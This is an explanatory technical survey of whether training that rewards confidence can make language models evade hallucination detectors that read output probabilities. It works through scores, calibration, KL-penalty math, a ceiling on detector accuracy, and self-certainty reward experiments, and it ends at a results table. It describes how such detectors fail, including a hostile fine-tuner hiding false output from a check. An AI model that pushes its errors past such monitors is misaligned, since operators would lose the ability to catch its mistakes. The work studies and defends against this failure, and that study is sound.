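# Can a language model trained under pressure learn to evade error detectors that read its output probabilities?

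## What these detectors measure and what would count as evading them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent statements that are false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and have built many detectors to find them automatically. One large family of detectors reads the probabilities the model computes while writing and flags an answer when those probabilities are low or spread out. These detectors don't need an encyclopedia or a second model to check the facts. They work because, on average, models put less probability on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

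The link between low confidence and error is only a correlation, and training can change it. Developers routinely train models to favor some outputs over others, and each round of training shifts the probabilities. If wrong answers end up looking as confident as right ones, the detector raises fewer alarms while the errors remain. How easily this happens, intentionally or not, and whether anyone can repair the detector afterwards depend a good deal on what the detector computes.

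### From logits to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

A program picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next position.

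In this example with invented numbers, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model's vocabulary has only four tokens: "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and an end mark. Their logits are 1.79, 0.69, 0 and 0, and the exponentials of those are about 6, 2, 1 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

Doubling every logit changes the exponentials to 36, 4, 1 and 1 and raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.86. The most likely token stays the same, so a program that always picks it gives the same answer, only with higher apparent confidence. Training can do something close to this, so a rise in confidence alone is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

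### Five scores

Suppose the program picks "Canberra". At the next position, the end mark gets probability 0.85 and the other three tokens get 0.05 each, and the program picks the end mark. A detector has to reduce these eight probabilities to one number.

The simplest choice is the sequence log-probability, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens actually written:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

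Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $T$ its number of tokens. The product is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and its natural logarithm is −0.67. A long answer multiplies many factors below one, so this score drops with length even when every step is confident. Perplexity corrects for that by averaging over tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid x)\right)$$

The example gives 1.40, where 1 would mean complete certainty. (Some benchmarks use the word for the logarithm of this quantity. The two put answers in the same order.)

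Token entropy also uses the tokens that the program did not pick. At each position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

which comes to 1.09 at the first position and 0.59 at the second, or 0.84 on average. With four tokens the highest possible value is 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

Self-certainty measures how far the distribution lies from that even spread. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from a uniform distribution $U$ to the model's own:

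$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log\frac{1/V}{p_t(v)}$$

$V$ is the vocabulary size. The two positions give 0.30 and 0.90, which average to a self-certainty of 0.60. Here a higher number means more confidence. The formula weights every token equally, so pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to zero raises self-certainty a lot, even though those tokens add almost nothing to entropy.

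All four scores mix up doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability three ways although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe three steps: sample several answers to the same question (typically ten), group them by meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if a separate language-inference model judges that each one implies the other. In the version that needs only counts, $p(C_k)$ is the share of samples in group $k$:

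$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k} p(C_k)\log p(C_k)$$

If seven of ten sampled answers are Canberra, however worded, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. Measuring it takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

A logit-based detector combines one of these scores with a threshold. For example, an operator might flag every answer with perplexity above 1.5 and send it to a person to check.

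### Calibration and ranking

People grade such detectors in two ways, and the two can disagree completely.

Calibration asks whether confidence matches the rate of correct answers: of all the answers given with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the recipe. Sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

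$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC measures ranking ability, which depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

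If four answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right, AUROC is 1 because every right answer outranks every wrong one. But calibration is very poor, because average confidence is 0.975 and accuracy is 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0.475. If all four answers instead have a confidence of 0.5, calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

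Something like the first case occurs in practice. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on several models. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, a perplexity-based score had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.74 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Its confidence values were useless as probabilities but sorted right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

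Bad calibration is easier to fix than scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. With a few hundred labelled answers, an operator can remap the scores, so that 0.98 means "about even odds", or move the threshold. Neither step changes the order of the answers, so neither can improve AUROC. If wrong answers score the same as right ones, no threshold will separate them.

### How well the detectors work before anyone adds pressure

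*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov and Panov, 2026) tests 16 methods on five models with 539 factual questions, each in several versions. One version has a single right answer, and another accepts any of several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). The table gives AUROC for these two versions, in that order.

| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
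|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.62 |

On clean trivia, these scores rank roughly three pairs in four correctly, sometimes slightly more. They fall in the second version because a question can have several equally good answers. If the model splits its probability evenly among $N$ right answers, each gets only $1/N$ and looks doubtful. Larger models are affected most, possibly because they can produce more of the valid answers. Vague questions led to the opposite failure. The models almost never asked what the user meant, and instead picked one reading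 and answered it with high probability.

GPT-4.1 got 511 of the 539 single-answer questions right, so its AUROC there is based on only 28 errors. When a model makes so few errors, even a decent detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 60 percent of GPT-4.1's errors and flags 20 percent of its right answers, which is about what an AUROC in the seventies allows. It would raise about 17 correct alarms and 102 false ones.

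The detectors do worse on other tasks. Ou and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark without showing any working. The model got nearly all of them wrong, and most of the detectors scored below chance. Perplexity scored 0.39, but that number is unreliable because there were so few right answers to rank. On programming problems, perplexity scored 0.64 and token entropy 0.55. *IUQ* (2026) also reports that token-probability methods get less effective as the text gets longer.

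The signal still appears in step-by-step reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) split reasoning into segments and found clearly higher average token entropy in the invalid ones. According to *U-Space* (2026), developers already use scores such as self-certainty to rank or filter whole chains of reasoning. *U-Space* also cites work showing that the length of the chain alone is a competitive confidence signal after a model has been trained to reason.

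The five models in the table had all been through ordinary instruction tuning, so the baseline "before anyone adds pressure" already includes whatever effect that tuning had on the signal. Outsiders also cannot run logit-based detectors on every model. Goloburda and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that read the text, because those models expose no token probabilities. For such systems, only the company that runs the model can read the signal.

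### Errors made with high confidence

All of these detectors are known to miss confident errors. If the distribution has a sharp peak on a wrong answer, every score above indicates confidence. In the rough division given by *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), errors from missing knowledge, randomness in sampling or drifting away from the source text often show up as uncertainty, but errors from wrong knowledge absorbed in training usually do not. Sampling more answers may not help, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer with high likelihood (*When the Wrong Key Wins*, 2026).

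Models can make confident errors even without a false belief of this kind. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. They first kept only questions that a model answered correctly every time, over one greedy answer and five random samples. They then put the same questions inside slightly different prompts, such as one in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as confident.

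They also checked whether these errors arose by chance. When the base version of Mistral-7B answered TriviaQA questions under two very different prompts, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28 percent, compared with about 5 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), put the share of errors that were confident at 9 to 43 percent. Both ranges cover only errors on questions the model could answer, under prompts the researchers chose to bring errors out, so they are not estimates of how many everyday mistakes are confident.

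*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. The researchers rephrased each question up to 30 times and identified the errors that persisted through every rephrasing without the model expressing doubt. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, a few of which also read the model's internal states, missed 34 percent of these errors on average. When an added instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell from 36 percent of the labelled errors to 4 percent, since the model now admitted doubt in most of these cases, but the detectors missed half of those that remained. Results varied widely among the seven detectors, so these averages are only a rough guide.

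None of this is evasion, because the confident errors existed before anyone trained against a detector. Finding such errors after training doesn't show evasion without a comparison to the number before training.

### How training rewards an output

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure gives the answer a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. Researchers in this field call the model "the policy", meaning the probability distribution over outputs that the training adjusts.

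Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that a program can check. He et al. give correct mathematics and successfully executed code as the standard cases, and credit the method with much of the recent progress in reasoning in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series. In the plain version, the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no term for confidence.

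Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each question, it samples a group of answers and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every score is zero and the question provides no training signal. But if the reward also increased with confidence, eight wrong answers would differ in reward, and the update would favour the most confident of them.

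Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from where it began. Many recipes therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a fixed earlier copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective that He and colleagues call standard is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]$$

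The first term is the expected reward $r$, and the second is the KL penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the probabilities close to the old ones, so any detector fitted to the old ones should still work. A small $\beta$ lets the probabilities change more, and some developers set $\beta$ to zero.

### Four reasons why alarms fall

Suppose a detector raises half as many alarms after a developer trains a model. That could be very good news. The invented figures below show four possible cases, each with 100 questions and the same detector and threshold. In all four, the number of alarms falls from 40 before training to 20 after.

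| | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Alarms on right answers | Alarms on wrong answers | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Fewer errors | 85 | 15 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| More abstention | 60 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Confidence raised everywhere | 60 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| Confidence raised on errors | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

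A detector may raise fewer alarms because the model makes fewer errors, or because it declines to answer questions where it used to guess. Users may or may not like the additional abstention, but in both cases errors fall by at least as much as alarms do.

Evasion means a fall in alarms without a matching fall in errors, and only the last two rows meet that definition. In both, the user gets 40 wrong answers with fewer warnings, but the two cases differ for the operator. If confidence has risen everywhere without changing how the answers rank, as with the doubled logits, a stricter threshold restores the old performance, and the detector again catches 30 errors with ten false alarms. If confidence has risen on the errors in particular, the detector catches only ten errors with ten false alarms, and the operator can catch the other 20 only by flagging a great many right answers as well. AUROC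 distinguishes the two cases, since it stays the same in the first and drops in the second.

Actual training will often mix all four, and abstentions complicate the measurement. Kim and colleagues found that uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest scores to answers that openly expressed doubt, above the confident errors that the detectors were meant to find. Counting "I don't know" as an error therefore makes a detector look better than it is. Dropping abstentions can make it look worse, because the errors most likely to become abstentions are the hesitant ones, which were the easiest to rank. AUROC on the remaining answers can then fall even if the model's confidence has not risen on any error. A fair comparison follows the same questions through training and reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

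Simhi and colleagues report that about 20 percent of the relevant errors in base Mistral-7B had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20 percent had 0.9 or more. An operator who kept the threshold set for the base model would miss many more errors. But the certainty of correct answers may also have risen, so this comparison alone does not show whether the detector became worse at ranking correct answers above errors.

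### Where the pressure comes from

Here, optimization pressure means any training that gives outputs a higher reward when the detector does not flag them. It can occur even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of its own. It can arise in three different ways.

Evasion can be a side effect of training a model for something else, such as helpful answers or correct mathematics, if that training also shifts the model's confidence. The training doesn't use the detector or its threshold, so there is no particular reason for confidence to shift more on wrong answers than on right ones, though it may. The developer may not notice unless somebody keeps checking the detector against labelled answers.

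Developers can also apply this pressure deliberately, by using the detector's own score as the reward. Labels are expensive, and if confident answers tend to be right, rewarding confidence looks like a way to train without them. He et al. list published methods that reward self-certainty, negative token entropy and sequence probability, which are nearly the same as the formulas given earlier in this section. A company that penalizes its model for every flagged answer, hoping to reduce hallucinations, would be doing something similar. In these cases the pressure acts on the same quantity that the detector reads. But the developer controls the training, and can set aside labelled questions and stop when confidence no longer tracks accuracy.

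The last source is a hostile fine-tuner, someone who continues training a model to get its false output past a check. This person can target the errors specifically, causing damage that a new threshold cannot undo, and has good reason to hide the result. Anyone who holds the weights can also change the probabilities, so safeguards that the original developer built into training may not survive. An operator who receives such a model cannot trust its confidence, and has no reliable baseline for comparison unless the original version is still available.

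## Theory: how reward changes the output distribution

A logit-based detector computes its scores from the same probabilities that training adjusts, so a reward that makes some outputs more probable also changes those scores. Anyone who knows the reward can therefore derive part of this effect mathematically before training the model.

Most of the calculations below assume that training can set the output probabilities for each question independently, and that it runs until it reaches the best distribution for the given reward. In a real network, all questions share the same parameters, and training usually stops before reaching that optimum.

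### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single question, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ before training and $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards. The KL-regularized objective from the previous section becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and the probabilities have to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for optimizing under a constraint. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

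$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ leaves $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also shows that $\pi^*$ is the only distribution that maximizes the objective. For any distribution $q$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $q$ to $\pi^*$, which is zero only when $q = \pi^*$.

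*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

It is easiest to use as a ratio of two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\;e^{\,(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had before training. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.39 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Whether an answer is true affects this change only through the reward $r$.

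If the reward is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of a right output rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ on every question. With $\beta = 0.5$, the chance of a right output rises from 10 percent to 45 percent on one question, and from 50 percent to 88 percent on another. Dymetman also calculates the $\beta$ needed to reach 90 percent, which is about 0.23 from a start of 10 percent and 0.45 from a start of 50 percent.

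### Rewarding agreement

One way to train a model without labels is majority voting. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. ("Majority" is used loosely, since the most common answer may have well under half the votes.) He et al. use this reward in their main theorem on sharpening.

Let $p_k$ be the total probability, at round $k$, of all outputs that end in the majority answer. The formula above gives the target for the next round:

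$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

A real update covers only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance from $p_k$ to this target. The theorem makes two assumptions: the majority answer stays the same in every round, and every round makes progress. It follows that $p_k$ converges to 1 and that the model converges to

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi_k(y) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'\in M}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} & \text{if } y\in M\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

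where $M$ is the set of outputs that end in the initial majority answer. All the probability ends up on the answer that was most common at the start, whether it was right or wrong.

In the proof, "progress" means that $\eta_k$ never falls below some fixed positive number. A rise in $p_k$ each round would not be enough, because the rises could get so small that $p_k$ levels off below 1. With full updates, the gap $1-p_k$ eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, but convergence is slower at first, while $p_k$ is small.

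The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because each round in the theorem measures distance from the current model, not the original one. If distance were always measured from the original model and the reward didn't change, training would stop at the first target. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that $k$ full updates, each measured from the current model, end at the same place as one update from the original model with $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.05, a much weaker penalty.

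He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, training a model separately on each with 1,024 sampled answers per round. The majority answer to each problem never changed in 50 rounds, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 percent to at least 98.5 percent.

The assumption that the majority answer stays stable is less safe when one network is trained on many questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model can earn the full majority reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Its answers would then be completely consistent, and a detector that looks for disagreement would find none. A theorem that treats questions one at a time can't predict this outcome. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) calls it global mode collapse and argues that developers can prevent it by applying no training signal to the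 answer tokens, so that only the reasoning before them changes.

### Two questions, worked through

Suppose a model's majority answer to question A has probability 0.60 and is right, while its majority answer to question B has probability 0.55 and is wrong. A developer trains the model on both questions with the majority-vote reward, using $\beta = 0.5$ and full updates.

The odds start at 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for A and 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 for B, and each update multiplies both by 7.39. The last two columns give the chance that all ten sampled answers match the majority answer.

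| | A (right) | B (wrong) | Ten samples agree, A | Ten samples agree, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| After one update | 0.917 | 0.900 | 42% | 35% |
| After two updates | 0.988 | 0.985 | 89% | 86% |

Before training, a detector with a threshold of 0.58 correctly flags B and passes A. After one update, it passes both. The model's preferred answer to B is still wrong, so this counts as evasion, even though nobody designed the training to evade the detector.

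An operator can repair this particular damage by moving the threshold from 0.58 to 0.987, the value that 0.58 becomes after two updates. This restores the old behaviour because the update applies the same increasing function to every starting probability, so A still ranks above B. The operator needs more than two decimal places, though, because the probabilities for A and B both round to 0.99.

A detector that samples answers does worse, because it has to estimate the probabilities from only a few of them. Suppose it scores each question by how many of ten samples give the majority answer. Before training, A gets the higher count about 59 percent of the time, with ties split evenly. After two updates, this falls to 51 percent. The gap between the underlying probabilities has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.003, and telling them apart as reliably as before would take nearly twenty times as many samples.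 Semantic entropy estimated from counts has the same problem.

Other detectors read the probability of one particular text, which is the probability of the answer multiplied by the probability of this wording given the answer. Majority voting rewards all wordings of the winning answer equally, so by the ratio formula the second factor never changes. The first factor goes to 1 on every question. In the limit, the score varies between texts only because some wordings are more common than others, and it no longer reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

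The ranking stays intact here because both questions move at the same pace. If the first update took B all the way to its target but A only halfway, A would be at 0.76 and B at 0.90, and the wrong answer would rank higher. In real training, progress can be unequal for many reasons, such as noisy gradients or a training set with more problems like B. When He and colleagues checked four problems, the one that started with the highest share finished second, although the final gaps were about the size of the sampling error.

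### Rewarding probability itself

Majority voting uses probabilities only to pick a winner. Some methods reward the probability directly, and the formula then takes a different shape. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, set the reward to the original model's own sequence log-probability, $r(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Since $e^{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/\beta}$, the optimum is

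$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ squares every probability and then rescales the results. For a one-token answer, this is the same as doubling the logits, which raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.86 in the earlier example. For longer outputs, doubling the logits at each token only approximates it. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening whole sequences favours tokens with more predictable continuations, compared with sharpening each token separately.

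They also derive when this makes a model more accurate. As $\alpha$ increases, expected accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability among the model's outputs for that question. Accuracy therefore rises if the more probable outputs tend to be right and falls if they tend to be wrong. Sampling from a sharpened distribution with $\alpha = 4$ raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, from 51 to 71 percent on 500 competition problems. In a network with random weights, the same procedure raised the average log-probability but left accuracy at zero.

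This covariance compares outputs to the same question, whereas AUROC compares answers to different questions. Sharpening never changes the order of outputs within a question, but it can change the order between questions because each question's probabilities are rescaled separately. Suppose the right answer to one question has probability 0.55 and its only rival has 0.45. A wrong answer to another question has probability 0.40, and its sixty rivals have 0.01 each. A detector that uses these probabilities ranks the right answer above the wrong one. After squaring and rescaling, the right answer has probability 0.60 and the wrong one has 0.96, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

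No new threshold can undo that reversal. In other examples sharpening would improve the ranking, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect one direction over the other. But even with no noise and the same $\alpha$ everywhere, sharpening can change the ranking as well as the scale.

Many published methods score outputs with the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. The reward then changes whenever the model does, so the formula gives only the target for the current round. He et al. sketch a proof that if more probable outputs always earn more under such a reward, each update widens the probability gap between them and less probable outputs. They exclude self-certainty from this argument because it can sometimes reward a less probable output more, but they expect it to push towards concentrated distributions too.

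### Rewarding only correctness

One full update of plain RLVR, which rewards only right answers, would help with question B from the two-question example. If the right answer holds the other 0.45 of the probability, the update raises it to 0.86 and removes the confident error.

Without the KL penalty, however, the objective is the total probability of right outputs. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state as Proposition 4.1 that without a term for entropy, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single right output. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that such solutions are among the optimal ones. Suppose a question has three right outputs, "5", "x = 5" and "The answer is 5". Giving the first output probability 1 earns the maximum reward, but so does any other way of dividing all the probability among the three, as they acknowledge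 in their appendix.

Dymetman makes the same point and adds that even a very small KL penalty breaks the tie. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the old distribution restricted to right outputs, which here gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

There are still reasons to expect concentration in practice. If a model has one adjustable logit for each whole output, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the logit of $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$. The gradient for an output that starts at probability 0.2 is therefore twice as large as for an equally correct one that starts at 0.1, and the gap between their probabilities grows until $J$ reaches 1 and learning stops. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to the expected-reward objective and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it.

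Dymetman's explanation is that a model can easily memorize one right output, but has much more difficulty spreading probability over all the right outputs in exactly their old proportions. When the model can't represent that ideal solution, a small $\beta$ favours whichever distribution it can represent that is most often right, which tends to be narrow. Dymetman's toy model writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The third token can depend only on the second, so the model can't represent the ideal solution. At $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model spread its probability over about 19 of the 27 possible sequences. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gave 97 percent of its probability to one sequence.

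On the training question itself, none of this makes a detector miss errors, because the model is certain and right. Missed errors would have to come from questions outside the training set, and Ma and colleagues argue that they might. A network's logits change continuously with its input, so if the model is almost certain on a training question, it will also be almost certain on inputs close enough to it. But a small change to the input can change the right answer. For example, altering one digit in an arithmetic problem changes the answer, and a model that is still certain of the old one is now confidently wrong.

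The argument is sound but incomplete. It doesn't give the size of the region in which the model stays certain, or the share of real questions that fall inside it. It also doesn't rule out that confidence rises just as much on unseen questions the model gets right, in which case the ranking might be preserved. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the reference model, but that result also concerns the training questions.

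### A ceiling on what any detector can do

However a model is trained, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of confidence scores for right and wrong answers limits how well a detector can rank the answers afterwards. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that fall in the set. For example, if half of the right answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones score above 0.9, and no other set of scores shows a larger gap, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap.

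A detector flags some set of scores. Let $h$ be the share of wrong answers it flags and $f$ the share of right answers it flags by mistake. By the definition of TV, $h$ can't exceed $f + \text{TV}$, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of $h$ against $f$, so

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min(f + \text{TV},\, 1)\,df \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.2 the ceiling is 0.68, and with 0.5 it is 0.875. The bound comes from research on telling machine-written text from human writing. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses it for the best possible detector, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) explains how it follows from the limit on $h$. The derivation works for any two distributions, so the bound also applies to right and wrong answers.

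An operator can't get past this ceiling by processing the scores further. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, includes a general proof that no function of a set of scores can separate two groups better than the scores themselves allow. If the two distributions are identical, every statistic computed from the scores has an AUROC of 0.5. Only new information can help, such as a different summary of the logits, the model's hidden states or a check against an outside source.

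More samples help an error detector only up to a point. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that several independent texts from the same source are easier to classify than one, because total variation distance grows with the number of texts. Sampling more answers to a question gives a better estimate of each answer's probability, but if right and wrong majority answers have the same distribution of probabilities, even a perfect estimate won't separate them.

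In the two-question example, training lowers the highest AUROC a sampling detector can reach. Before training, the total variation distance between the ten-sample counts for A and B is 0.13, which limits the AUROC to at most 0.62. After two updates, the distance is 0.024 and the limit is 0.52. A detector that can read the exact probabilities of A and B loses nothing, because they remain just as distinguishable.

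### What the theory leaves open

These results don't determine whether real training moves the two distributions together. If training raises every score by the same increasing function, TV and AUROC stay unchanged, however extreme the confidence becomes. If the scores of wrong answers rise more than those of right answers, the distributions can merge. They can also move apart if a reward for correctness carries over to new questions and the remaining errors are mostly low-confidence. All three outcomes are compatible with the KL-regularized optimum, because with a suitable reward it can be any distribution that gives every possible output some probability, so theory sets no lower bound above zero on TV.

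Most of the uncertainty is about generalization. The formulas describe how a reward changes the probabilities for a question in the training set. A deployed detector mostly handles other questions, and the formulas have no term for how an update on one question affects the probabilities for another.

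## Experiments that reward the model for being confident

Training runs can show how an update on one question affects the model's behavior on others, which the formulas don't cover. Several research groups have rewarded models for their own confidence to improve reasoning without answer labels. Their studies also test what happens when a detector's score becomes the training target.

These experiments are imperfect tests because most track only reward and accuracy. These measures can reveal evasion, but not whether right answers still rank above wrong ones in confidence.

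### Self-certainty as the only reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Its method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty as the reward. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and a program computes the self-certainty of each from the model's own probabilities, without checking whether the answer is right.

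The table gives the accuracy of the 3B model, in percent, after training with different rewards. MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

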